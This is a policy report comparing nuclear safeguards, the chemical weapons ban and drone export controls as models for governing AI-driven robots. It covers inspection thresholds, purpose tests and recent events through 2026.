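|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 16 | 50% |
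| 263 kg | 33 | 95% |

A thief who took enough material for one bomb would hardly change the odds of an alarm. To detect that theft with 95 percent confidence, the plant would have to reduce its measurement error from 1 percent to about 0.03 percent.

More frequent stocktakes make sudden losses easier to detect. If the plant balanced its accounts every month, each balance would cover about 667 kilograms and have an error of just under 7 kilograms, ignoring errors in measuring the leftover stock. Inspectors would then have a 95 percent chance of noticing a sudden loss of 22 kilograms. But an insider could still take a little each month, and an instrument with a constant bias could hide the loss every time.

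For these reasons, the IAEA supplements accounting with surveillance, seals, environmental sampling and checks of the plant against its declared design. A thief has to defeat these measures as well as keep the missing amount within the measurement error.

### What each failure changed

Accounting covers only the material that a state declares, and several of the worst failures happened elsewhere.

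In 1974, India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. This didn't violate the NPT, because India had never signed it. The following year, supplier countries began meeting as what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1978 they published common export rules. They agreed to sell listed items only to buyers that accepted safeguards on them, and to be especially careful with enrichment and reprocessing technology. The group isn't based on a treaty, and each government still decides on its own licences. Members can also make exceptions for diplomatic reasons, as they did in 2008 when they exempted India from their rule that a buyer must accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities.

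Iraq had signed the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the material it declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers uncovered a large secret enrichment programme, partly at a site the IAEA had been visiting for years. The suppliers' group responded by adding dual-use goods to its controls. The IAEA set out to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. States can decline to sign the protocol, but those that accept it give the IAEA more information, for example about their uranium mines, and let inspectors into more places. The IAEA can conclude that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use only if the protocol is in force there, and it first reached that conclusion for a country in 1999.

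Inspectors detected a problem in North Korea more than a decade before it tested a bomb, but nobody managed to prevent the test. In 1992, their analysis of samples suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. When the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended that decision during talks with the United States, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but the treaty still allows a member to withdraw with three months' notice.

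Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment programme, sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His network ordered parts from ordinary engineering firms, including one in Malaysia, a country outside the suppliers' group. The network collapsed after Western governments intercepted a shipment to Libya in 2003. The following year, the Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every country to control sensitive exports and to prohibit private groups from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. Controls that had started with a few government-owned plants now had to cover private workshops around the world.

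### Iran and the treaty in 2026

The IAEA has a different problem in Iran, where inspectors have lost track of uranium they had already measured since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Before the bombing, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. That uranium would contain about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

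A second war began on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear sites. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September but have had no access to other facilities. That month, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. In November, the agency reported that it couldn't rule out the diversion of declared material. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling" at a board meeting soon afterwards. Iran's deputy foreign minister has said that inspectors can't visit the damaged sites until the war ends permanently and Iran's conditions are met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. The IAEA's director general had said a month earlier that there were no signs of Iran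 repairing or rebuilding the sites, which is somewhat reassuring but doesn't show what has happened to the uranium.

The treaty is under strain. Its members hold a review conference roughly every five years, and the one that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to finish without an agreed document. The last conference to agree on one was in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), negotiators had already weakened the text by removing a reference to Iran's "non-compliance", expressions of concern about North Korea's programme, and a direct call for Washington and Moscow to negotiate a replacement for New START, which had expired in February.

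Jiji Press attributes the conference's failure to disagreement over disarmament, while *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) blames a deadlock over Iran and argues that these conferences shouldn't focus on regional issues. Six months later, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still described divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the three parts of the treaty's bargain. The treaty remains in force without an agreed review, but its members disagree about whether others are keeping their side of the bargain.

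### Looking for a robot's fissile material

Researchers who want to apply nuclear lessons to AI have mostly treated advanced computer chips as the counterpart of fissile material. Hatz describes one such proposal, "Chips for Peace", modelled on President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. Participating countries would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict supplies of essential inputs to countries that stayed out. For robots, two further candidates are the joints that move their limbs and the rare-earth magnets that make compact electric motors powerful. The ratings below are rough judgements.

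| | Fissile material | AI chips | High-torque joints | Rare-earth magnets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Every nuclear weapon needs it | Essential for training advanced models; a simple robot needs much less | Essential for strong arms and legs, but not for rotors or wheels | Important for light, strong motors |
| Scarcity | High | High for the most advanced chips | Moderate | High, especially in processing |
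| Substitutes | None | Older chips, better algorithms or rented computing | Costlier joints from outside China | Weaker magnets or bulkier motors |
| Civilian demand | Limited | Enormous | Growing | Enormous |
| Traceability | Good, though imperfect in large plants | Fair, if makers keep registers | Fair, if makers number the parts | Poor |

Of the possible equivalents to fissile material in a robot, chips have the most developed case. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a global chip register, identity checks on buyers and limits built into the hardware. The aim is to stop anyone from training a model with more computation than a set threshold, such as 10^25 calculations. They concede that better algorithms will keep reducing the computing power that a capable model needs, so experts would have to revise the threshold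 regularly. The 8-kilogram figure for plutonium needs much less revision because the physics of a chain reaction stays the same.

The comparison between chips and fissile material also fits robots less well than it fits AI in general. Every bomb needs its own fissile material, but a developer can train a model once and copy it to any number of robots. The computer inside each robot is far less powerful than the data centre that trained the model. A developer can also use chips in another country over a network, which is impossible with plutonium. In November 2026, Washington moved to curb China's remote access to advanced AI chips in foreign data centres, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China to require export licences for big legged robots* (2026).

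Joints are closer to the physical danger, since a robot with weak joints can't lift much or hit anyone very hard. But they are much easier to replace than fissile material. Morgan Stanley estimated that the actuators for one humanoid cost about $22,000 from China in 2025 and about $58,000 on average from elsewhere, according to Modern Robotics & A.I., which cites Ars Technica. These third-hand figures may be wrong, but if they are roughly right, a buyer who loses access to Chinese actuators pays an extra $36,000 per robot. That could make the robots unprofitable for a warehouse operator, but an army would probably pay it. A control that works mainly by raising prices would therefore deter commercial buyers more than the military buyers it most needs to stop.

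Magnets have the most concentrated supply. The same article cites a March 2026 warning from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, that China's near monopoly on some robot inputs, including rare-earth processing, gives Beijing leverage. But cars, wind turbines and household electronics use these magnets too. After China began requiring licences for some of the magnets in April 2025, several foreign carmakers had to pause production. Magnets are also small and easy to salvage from old equipment, and they emit no radiation to help inspectors find them.

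Material accounting might transfer better than any of these inputs. A finished robot is a countable item, so a register of robots wouldn't have the measurement error of a plutonium plant. It would be harder to judge how much a missing robot matters, because robots have no equivalent of a significant quantity. Even one can do some harm, and the potential harm grows with the number. The register also wouldn't show what software the robots were running.

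### The case for controlling inputs

Controls on robot parts could be useful even if some parts escaped them. If 1 percent of a large plant's plutonium went missing, it could be enough for ten bombs. If 1 percent of the robot joints under control went missing, they might be enough for a few hundred machines, each dangerous mainly to people nearby. The attack on the Los Angeles ports that Vermeer and colleagues imagine relies on many machines acting together. Restricting the supply of joints could make such a force harder to assemble secretly, and large orders might give other governments some warning.

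Controls on parts also avoid the need to inspect AI models. An official can count a robot's joints without learning a company's software secrets, so states that would refuse a more intrusive check might accept this one.

Access to supplies can also be a reward for compliance, as it is under the NPT. Governments could let companies that make robot joints sell freely to robot companies that register their machines and protect their software updates, but require special permission for sales to anyone else. This would place the burden on a fairly small number of manufacturers rather than on ordinary owners.

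### The case against

Groves's mistake about uranium shows that a chokepoint may not last. The large price gap for actuators gives companies outside China a reason to find cheaper ways of making them, and every refused licence would strengthen that reason. Enrichment plants have few legitimate customers, so there was never much of a commercial market to fund new competitors, but the market for robot joints could soon be very large.

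The countries that hold the chokepoints are rivals. China will require export licences for integrated robot joints from 29 December 2026, while the United States restricts advanced chips. Each is controlling something the other needs, so these measures look more like economic leverage than a shared effort to prevent harm. Boudreaux and colleagues, in Hatz's summary, argue that rivals won't regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. They think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers see a common benefit in restraint, as the superpowers eventually did with nuclear weapons. Hatz also notes that controls run by a group of advanced countries could deepen global inequality, a complaint critics have long made about the nuclear regime.

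The most serious objection is that many harmful uses of robots need no new parts. An owner who jailbreaks a warehouse robot, or an attacker who hijacks it through an update, uses joints and chips bought legally years before. Controlling inputs might slow a government trying to build a robot army, but would do very little about robots already at work.

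## How does the chemical weapons ban govern substances that industry needs?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans weapons made from materials that industry buys in bulk. Its drafters couldn't restrict those materials as tightly as governments restrict plutonium without closing much of the chemical industry. So they banned toxic chemicals only for some purposes and gave inspectors lists of the chemicals most worth checking. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections and has 193 member states, according to Wasil and colleagues.

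### A ban based on purpose

The treaty's general purpose criterion, set out in Article II, counts toxic chemicals and their ingredients as chemical weapons unless they are intended for permitted purposes and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes", in the text published by the OPCW. A chemical is toxic if its action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals.

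The treaty permits four kinds of purpose:

- peaceful work, such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that don't depend on toxicity, such as rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including riot control

Even when a chemical has an innocent purpose, the amount must be plausible for that purpose. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this the principle of consistency. A laboratory that tests gas masks can satisfy it with a few grams of nerve agent, but not with several tonnes.

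The treaty has a narrower test for hardware. A bomb or shell is a chemical weapon only if it was "specifically designed" to do harm by releasing toxic chemicals. Other equipment counts only if it was specifically designed for use with such munitions, so an ordinary pump isn't illegal just because it could spray poison. Each component of a chemical weapon also counts as a chemical weapon, even if stored separately.

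### Where inspectors look

The criterion covers far more chemicals than inspectors could check, so the treaty has three schedules of chemicals that countries must report and open to inspection. A chemical's absence from the schedules doesn't make it legal as a weapon. The *Handbook on Chemicals* from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty, describes a 2024 OPCW handbook that covers 2,236 scheduled chemicals.

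The inspection rules in the table come from *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a UK government guide for manufacturers.

| Category | What it covers | Sites open to inspection | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Chemical weapons with little or no other use, such as sarin | Every declared production facility | 24 hours | No limit |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals with limited commercial use | Above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours |
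| Schedule 3 | Former weapons and ingredients that industry uses in bulk | Above 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other plants | Organic chemicals on no schedule | Above 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |

Countries must declare many sites that are too small for inspection. The declaration threshold for Schedule 3 is 30 tonnes a year, according to the treaty text in FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. For Schedule 2, NACWC's *Thresholds* indicates that it is generally a tenth of the inspection threshold. Countries must also declare plants that make more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled organic chemicals a year, or more than 30 tonnes of a single one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. Many nerve and blister agents contain those elements, and a plant that can handle them could probably switch to making weapons more easily than most.

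The treaty also limits how often inspectors can visit. A country's Schedule 3 sites and other plants can together receive three inspections a year plus 5 percent of the number of sites declared, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites can receive eight inspections a year. A country with 1,000 can receive only 20, so the average site would wait 50 years for a visit. Inspectors choose the sites by weighted random selection, so a manufacturer can't be sure it won't be inspected.

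### Phosgene and chlorine

Phosgene kills by filling the lungs with fluid, and armies used it in the First World War. Industry uses it to make polyurethane, polycarbonate plastic, dyes, pesticides and medicines. It is the first chemical listed in Schedule 3 of the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*. CISTEC, a Japanese export control organisation, advises companies to confirm what a buyer wants phosgene for, because military demand is hard to tell from civilian demand.

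A factory that expects to make 50,000 tonnes of phosgene next year must declare its location, its main activities and the purpose of the phosgene. It gives the amount only as a range, here 10,000 to 100,000 tonnes. Inspectors couldn't detect the loss of a few hundred tonnes from that declaration, so they have to examine the factory's own records.

Those records are informative because chemistry determines how much phosgene a factory needs to make a given amount of plastic. Each repeating unit of polycarbonate made from phosgene uses up one molecule of it, so 1,000 tonnes of the plastic needs about 390 tonnes of phosgene. If a factory made 450 tonnes of phosgene and sold 1,000 tonnes of plastic, it would have to account for the other 60 tonnes. Some might be in storage and some might have gone to waste, but the factory should have evidence of both. This calculation, known as a mass balance,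 resembles the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep for plutonium.

Exports must also pass a purpose test. Before shipping phosgene to a country outside the treaty, a member must obtain a certificate listing the end users, end uses and quantities, with a promise that nobody will pass the chemical on.

Chlorine is not on any of the convention's schedules, although waterworks and plastics manufacturers use huge amounts of it and armies have used it as a choking agent. The rules for other chemical plants don't cover it either, because it is an element rather than an organic compound. A company can therefore run a chlorine factory without declaring it to the OPCW.

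Chlorine counts as a chemical weapon as soon as someone intends to poison people with it. In 2023, OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped two chlorine cylinders on apartment buildings in Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. They relied on evidence from the attack, such as the cylinders and the victims' injuries. Routine inspections of chlorine factories would have helped little, because two cylinders hold a tiny share of the chlorine that industry uses.

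### An inspection at a factory

Suppose the phosgene factory is in Britain. The OPCW gives at least 120 hours' notice of an inspection, and a team of two to four inspectors flies to one of six approved airports. British officials meet the team, check its equipment against an approved list and accompany it to the factory, where a manager briefs the inspectors on the site for up to three hours.

The inspectors then walk round the production plant, control room, warehouses, laboratories and waste treatment facilities. They can also ask to visit the first aid room. The UK government advises some companies to prepare for questions about special detectors, air filters and the medicines on site. These details could expose a false account of what the factory makes. For example, a company that claims to make paint ingredients would have trouble explaining why it stocks nerve agent antidotes.

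After the tour, inspectors compare the declaration with production logs, invoices, delivery notes and stock records. They occasionally check samples for scheduled chemicals, watching as factory staff collect each one. At a Schedule 3 site, they aim in particular to confirm that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals. They have 24 hours for all this, and up to another 24 to write a preliminary report, which the company can review for mistakes and trade secrets.

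Companies can protect secrets unrelated to the treaty through managed access. They may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers or let inspectors choose a few buildings at random instead of seeing all of them. The company still has to show that the site complies with the treaty, and using these measures routinely is likely to arouse suspicion. Before the inspectors leave, British officials check that the inspectors have erased their own computers' hard drives.

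Small errors in declarations are common. A more serious but very rare finding, called an uncertainty, arises if inadequate records prevent a mass balance or if inspectors can't see enough to rule out Schedule 1 chemicals. Under British law, a company can also be prosecuted for failing to keep adequate records.

### The inspection nobody has requested

Routine inspections cover only declared sites. To deal with secret ones, the treaty allows any member to request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the procedure. The accused country gets at least 12 hours' warning before the inspectors arrive in the country. It can negotiate over the boundary of the site and the extent of access, but it must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival. Meanwhile,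 the inspectors can record and search vehicles leaving the site. Under "managed access", the country can withhold some things from inspectors, but it must then make every reasonable effort to prove by other means that what it withheld isn't related to chemical weapons.

A government could therefore have about five days to clean up, but inspectors who monitor the exits and take soil and air samples might still detect a large production plant.

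No country has ever requested or received a challenge inspection, according to the current version of the UK government's guide, which dates from 2023 or later. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US-led coalition should have requested one instead of launching air strikes in April 2018. Governments may hesitate because they don't want to reveal their intelligence, provoke a request against themselves or lose face if inspectors find nothing. Some American officials and analysts have worried that challenge inspections will lose their deterrent effect if nobody requests them.

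The OPCW's secretariat can't use this power on behalf of member states. The director-general explained in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) that the secretariat cannot initiate an investigation and that only member states can take decisive action.

### Declared weapons and hidden ones

The treaty's greatest achievement is that its members have destroyed all the chemical weapons stockpiles they declared, which together held just over 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States completed the process when it destroyed its last declared munitions in July 2023, and OPCW (2024) records that member states acknowledged this later that year.

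Some older weapons remain. Japan is still clearing chemical munitions that its army abandoned in China during the Second World War. Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026), from Chinese state media, reports that Japan has missed four deadlines and that the next is in 2027.

Syria was a much more serious failure. It joined the treaty in 2013 under threat of air strikes, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus. It declared 26 locations and gave up a large stockpile, which other countries helped destroy, but inspectors doubted that the declaration was complete. In December 2024, after 11 years of questions, the head of the OPCW said that 19 issues were still unresolved. Inspectors suspected that about 100 more sites might have been involved.

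After Bashar al-Assad's government fell that month, the new authorities let inspectors into places that his government had kept closed. In May 2026, the inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, according to Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Syria counted 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions, along with materials for making sarin (Karabacak, 2026, *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found*). Some of the munitions resembled those used at Ghouta. Russia's delegate to the UN Security Council questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame, according to UN News' *Syria*.

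In August, inspectors confirmed the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). They identified more suspected chemical weapons equipment in early November, Asharq Al-Awsat reports. By then, Syria had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents.

The inspectors had been right to distrust Syria's declaration. They exposed gaps in it by asking questions, but they couldn't find the missing weapons without access to the sites and the people who had worked there. Nuclear inspectors had faced the same limit in Iraq more than 20 years earlier.

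### Poisons on no list

Novichok nerve agents tested the criterion in a different way. In 2018, attackers used one against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England. He survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, later died from exposure to it. Britain blames Russia, which denies responsibility.

The schedules didn't name Novichok agents at the time, but the attack was still a violation because the general purpose criterion covers any toxic chemical used to poison people. In November 2019, member states agreed to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, and this took effect in June 2020. The change obliged countries to declare any production and open it to inspection, but it didn't stop secret use. The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a Novichok agent in August 2020. Britain considers it highly likely that Russia killed him with the toxin epibatidine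 in 2024, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

These poisonings required tiny amounts, and checking mass balances at large factories is a poor way to find a laboratory that needs to make only a few grams.

Whether the use of a riot control agent such as tear gas is legal can depend on its purpose. Police may use tear gas on a crowd at home, but an army may not use it as a method of warfare. In a national report in November 2026, Ukraine concluded that Russian forces were using riot control agents on the battlefield. Britain said in a statement that staff at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) considered the report's methods sound, and it called for the organisation to identify those responsible. Members have disagreed about whether the OPCW should have that role. Investigators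 cannot establish a violation from the canister alone, so they need evidence of who used it and how.

### The same test without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has a similar purpose test. It bans microbes and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. But it has no inspectorate, which helped the Soviet Union violate it secretly for years. Members exchange information voluntarily, consult each other about suspected violations and hold review conferences.

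Only the chemical treaty has inspections, a difference that Vaynman and Volpe's scores couldn't explain. Part of the reason may be that quantities reveal more about chemical weapons than about biological ones. A government that wants to use phosgene on a battlefield needs tonnes of it, along with storage tanks and a way to load it into weapons. A microbiologist can grow a large stock of bacteria from a small sample and destroy it before anyone visits, so the size of a sample indicates little about how much could be produced later. The American objections of 2001 also contributed to the difference between the treaties.

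The history of the two treaties suggests that a purpose test can set a broad legal limit without inspections, but that checking whether anyone complies with the limit requires other evidence.

### A purpose rule for robots

Harris distinguishes definitions of dual-use technology based on an item's characteristics from definitions based on its users and context. The general purpose criterion belongs mainly to the second group, which seems promising for machines as adaptable as robots. A national law modelled on the criterion might read:

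> A robot is a prohibited weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, and its equipment, its software and the number of robots held fit that purpose. Permitted purposes are peaceful work, protection such as bomb disposal, and military or police duties under separate laws. Only military and police forces may hold a device specifically designed to attach a weapon to a robot.

This rule is weaker than the chemical ban because it lets armies have armed robots. Whether states should give up some of those robots is a question for the talks on autonomous weapons.

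Suppose a security company owns a four-legged robot that reads gauges at a phosgene factory by day. At night, an employee mounts a gun on it and sends it to patrol a private estate, using an AI model to follow people who come close. The robot is clearly a prohibited weapon at night. If the company intends to arm it every evening, it is also a weapon during the day, just as chlorine intended for a bomb is a weapon while still in storage. Police could therefore act before anyone is shot.

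They would still have to prove intent. An official who visited at noon would find a robot doing inspections with a camera. The table compares what an official could learn from this robot and from the phosgene.

| Evidence | Phosgene | The robot |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Has industrial uses, but a customer with no use for it is suspicious | The same model suits both jobs |
| Quantity | A surplus needs an explanation | One robot is enough for both jobs |
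| Output | The amount of plastic indicates how much phosgene the factory needed | A day's gauge readings don't use up the robot |
| Equipment | Filling machines and munitions would be incriminating | A gun mount would be incriminating, but the owner can remove it in minutes |
| Records | Invoices and stock records should agree | Task logs and software versions could reveal the patrol, unless the owner deletes or falsifies them |

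The robot's type reveals less about its intended use because its makers design it for many jobs. If the permitted purpose is "general assistance", almost any ability fits. The schedules work partly because some chemicals, such as sarin, have hardly any legitimate use. Governments could put purpose-built armed robots in a similar category, but the robot in this example is an ordinary commercial model.

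Quantities are less informative for robots than for chemicals because using a robot doesn't consume it. Phosgene made into plastic is no longer available as a weapon, but a robot is still available after its inspection round and may be idle for the next 12 hours.

The nearest equivalent to a mass balance would be an account of the robot's time and energy. Suppose its battery lasts for one inspection round and the factory needs three rounds a day. If the charging station records five full charges, two are unexplained. They might have an innocent explanation, such as an unarmed patrol or a test. The company could avoid the record by using a spare battery and another charger. A log that the manufacturer protected against tampering would be stronger evidence, especially if it recorded the payload's weight and each software change.

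Managed access creates a further problem because much of the important evidence about the robot is on its computer. Inspectors at a chemical factory can usually do their work even if the company covers its computers, since the most important evidence is in pipes, tanks and samples. The treaty also lets a country restrict a sample test to whether listed chemicals are present, which protects other secrets. Nobody has a comparably reliable test that would reveal only whether an AI model can track a person for a gun. Five days could also pass before a challenge inspection, which would be ample time to reinstall the original model.

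A purpose rule would work better against groups of robots. A company with enough warehouse work for 20 robots would struggle to justify having 500, much as a laboratory would struggle to justify several tonnes of nerve agent. The rule would also cover new models and payloads before officials listed them, as the chemical treaty did with Novichok agents. Courts already infer intention from messages, purchases and earlier behaviour, and a gun mount hidden in the company's van could support a conviction even if the robot itself looked harmless.

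The gun mount may therefore be a better target for inspection than the robot. The chemical treaty applies its purpose test to chemicals, but it covers munitions and equipment only if they were specifically designed for chemical weapons. A mount that absorbs recoil and connects a trigger to a robot's computer has few civilian uses, so officials could often identify it by sight. A determined owner could still improvise a mount from a clamp and a small motor, or use the robot's own arm to hold the gun.

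## Why did drone controls loosen as drones spread?

Drones are probably the closest precedent for robots that run on general AI models. A drone's use depends on its payload and software, so the same aircraft can film a building site, spray a crop or drop an explosive. For nearly 40 years, governments have tried to control drones mainly through control parameters, which are measurable thresholds such as range, payload or flying time. Ordinary commercial products have since passed several of those thresholds.

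### A test designed for nuclear missiles

In April 1987, the United States, Canada, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Japan announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which now has 35 members. They agree on guidelines and a list of items, then apply them through their own export laws. The MTCR isn't a treaty, and no member can veto another's exports.

The founders of the Missile Technology Control Regime wanted to stop the spread of missiles that could carry a nuclear warhead, and they needed a test that officials could apply to a missile's specifications. They chose to ask whether the missile could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, they considered 500 kilograms the minimum weight of a first-generation nuclear warhead and 300 kilometres the shortest useful distance for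 a strategic strike.

Systems that meet both thresholds belong to Category I. Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer*, members apply "a strong presumption to deny" exports of these systems, whatever their purpose, and refuse to export the factories that make them. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, Category II includes systems that can fly 300 kilometres but carry less. Members consider those exports case by case. In 1993, members extended the regime to missiles for chemical and biological weapons, which can be much lighter than a nuclear warhead. The guidelines also contain an end-use control that takes effect if a government warns an exporter that an item may be intended for such a missile.

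The Arms Control Association notes that the regime has had some success against missiles. Argentina, Egypt and Iraq abandoned a joint ballistic missile program, and Poland and the Czech Republic destroyed their ballistic missiles, partly to improve their chances of joining the regime. But North Korea and Iran continued to develop missiles and began to sell them.

### Trading payload for range

An aircraft can usually fly farther with a lighter load. A manufacturer could exploit this by advertising a payload just under 500 kilograms for a drone that could carry more over a shorter range. The regime's annex therefore requires officials to consider the trade-off between range and payload.

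For a rough estimate, let U be the total weight of fuel and payload that a drone can lift, P the weight of the payload and b the fuel it burns per kilometre. The range R is then:

R = (U − P) / b

A hypothetical drone can lift 700 kilograms of fuel and payload and burns half a kilogram of fuel per kilometre. With its advertised payload of 400 kilograms, it can carry 300 kilograms of fuel and fly 600 kilometres. With 500 kilograms of payload, it can carry 200 kilograms of fuel and still fly 400 kilometres, so it belongs in Category I. If it burned 0.8 kilograms per kilometre, it could carry the heavier payload only 250 kilometres and would fall into Category II. Real calculations are more complicated, because an aircraft burns less fuel as it gets lighter and its frame has to be strong enough for the extra payload.

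Officials measure a drone's range as the distance it can fly one way, so a drone that can fly 200 kilometres and return has a range of 400 kilometres. They also ignore operating restrictions and the reach of the radio link, so a manufacturer can't avoid the threshold with a software limit that a buyer might remove. Regulators could rate robots in the same way, by what the body could do with any software.

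### Why the missile rule covered large drones

The guidelines cover all means of delivering weapons of mass destruction "other than manned aircraft". In 1987, an uncrewed aircraft that met the thresholds of carrying half a tonne for 300 kilometres was most likely a cruise missile. By the late 2000s, the United States was flying large drones that could watch a target for hours, fire a missile and return to base. One of them, the Reaper, can carry about 1,700 kilograms and fly about 1,850 kilometres, so it easily meets both thresholds. An F-16 fighter can carry several times as much, but the regime doesn't cover it because it has a pilot.

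In *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, Ford (2020), then a US assistant secretary of state, called the regime "gravely out of date" for many drones. He argued that they met the technical definition but did not pose the nuclear threat that the definition was meant to capture.

### Three American reinterpretations

In March 2018, the United States proposed that members treat drones slower than 800 kilometres per hour as Category II. Cruise missiles and the most advanced combat drones would stay in Category I. Such changes need consensus, and some members were still resisting after two years of talks, including five meetings of technical experts.

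The United States adopted the speed limit by itself in July 2020. Ford argued that this was consistent with the guidelines because a presumption can be overcome, like the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial. He also noted that each government makes its own export decisions. Officials would still examine every sale, and buyers couldn't arm an unarmed drone without American permission. But the guidelines also limit Category I exports to "rare occasions", and a standing exception for a whole class of aircraft is hard to reconcile with that. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes the change partly to a wish to increase sales.

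Ford blamed the problem on fixed technical parameters, which can become outdated even if they were wise at first. His solution was another fixed parameter, a speed threshold of 800 kilometres per hour. The Reaper cruises at less than half that speed, but faster jet-powered drones could eventually make the new threshold outdated too.

The Biden administration allowed more flexibility in January 2025 but still ruled out transfers of production facilities. In September 2025, the second Trump administration went further and began treating large drones more like crewed military aircraft than like missiles. Elizabeth Dent and Grant Rumley, two former Pentagon officials, welcomed the announcement in Military Times but complained that it didn't make clear which drones the United States would sell, or to whom.

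### Did restraint hand sales to rivals?

Supporters of these changes argue that American restraint mainly helped other sellers. Ford warned that the regime was shutting its members out of a growing market and leaving it to the suppliers that cared least about proliferation. Dent and Rumley wrote in Military Times that Jordan, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Iraq, all American partners, had bought Chinese drones, some after Washington had repeatedly turned them down. Some had also worked with Beijing to make drones.

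Turkey fits this argument less well than China does, because it has belonged to the regime since 1997. Its best-known armed drone, the Bayraktar TB2, carries about 150 kilograms, far below the 500-kilogram Category I threshold, so Turkey could export it widely without overcoming the strong presumption of denial that applied to the Reaper. That threshold was never a good way to limit drones that carry small guided weapons.

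Critics of the looser policy replied that the regime depends on its members' example. They argued that if the United States can reinterpret the rules for drones it wants to sell, Russia can do the same for missiles. They also warned that a buyer might use armed drones against civilians or let others get the technology. Dent and Rumley share some of these concerns. They say competing with China "is not, in itself, a strategy", and they want strict conditions on buyers and better oversight.

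The United States approved the sale of eight MQ-9Bs, a newer relative of the Reaper, to Qatar in March 2025, and Saudi Arabia was reportedly seeking up to 100 drones of the MQ-9 family. Both cases show unmet demand for American drones, but not that they would replace Chinese ones, since Saudi Arabia already had Chinese drones and may want both. American restraint failed to keep armed drones out of the Middle East, but it may have delayed the arrival of the most capable ones.

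### From 30 minutes to three hours

The Commerce Department controls exports of civilian drones through a separate list, which draws on the Wassenaar Arrangement's list. Wassenaar's members refined their drone controls in December 2014, according to the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015). At the beginning of 2026, the American list covered drones that could fly beyond the operator's sight and stay in the air for at least an hour. It also covered those that could fly for 30 minutes to an hour, if they could take off and remain stable in gusts of about 46 kilometres per hour. Exporters needed a licence for every country except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom.

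In January, the department dropped the licence requirement for the group with less than an hour's endurance for buyers in certain partner countries. Cozen O'Connor's *Recent Updates To U.S. Export Control Regulations Further Ease UAV Restrictions* (2026) lists 40 such countries, including India, Japan and Turkey. In August, the department removed the gust test and raised the endurance threshold for national security controls from 30 minutes to three hours. The table shows the effect on three civilian drones, assuming each has a range under 300 kilometres, no sensitive equipment and a civilian buyer.

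| Drone | Before January 2026 | From January | From August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies for 45 minutes, stable in strong gusts | Licence needed except for three countries | No licence for 40 countries | No licence for most of the world |
| Flies for two hours | Licence needed except for three countries | No change | No licence for most of the world |
| Flies for four hours | Licence needed except for three countries | No change | No change |

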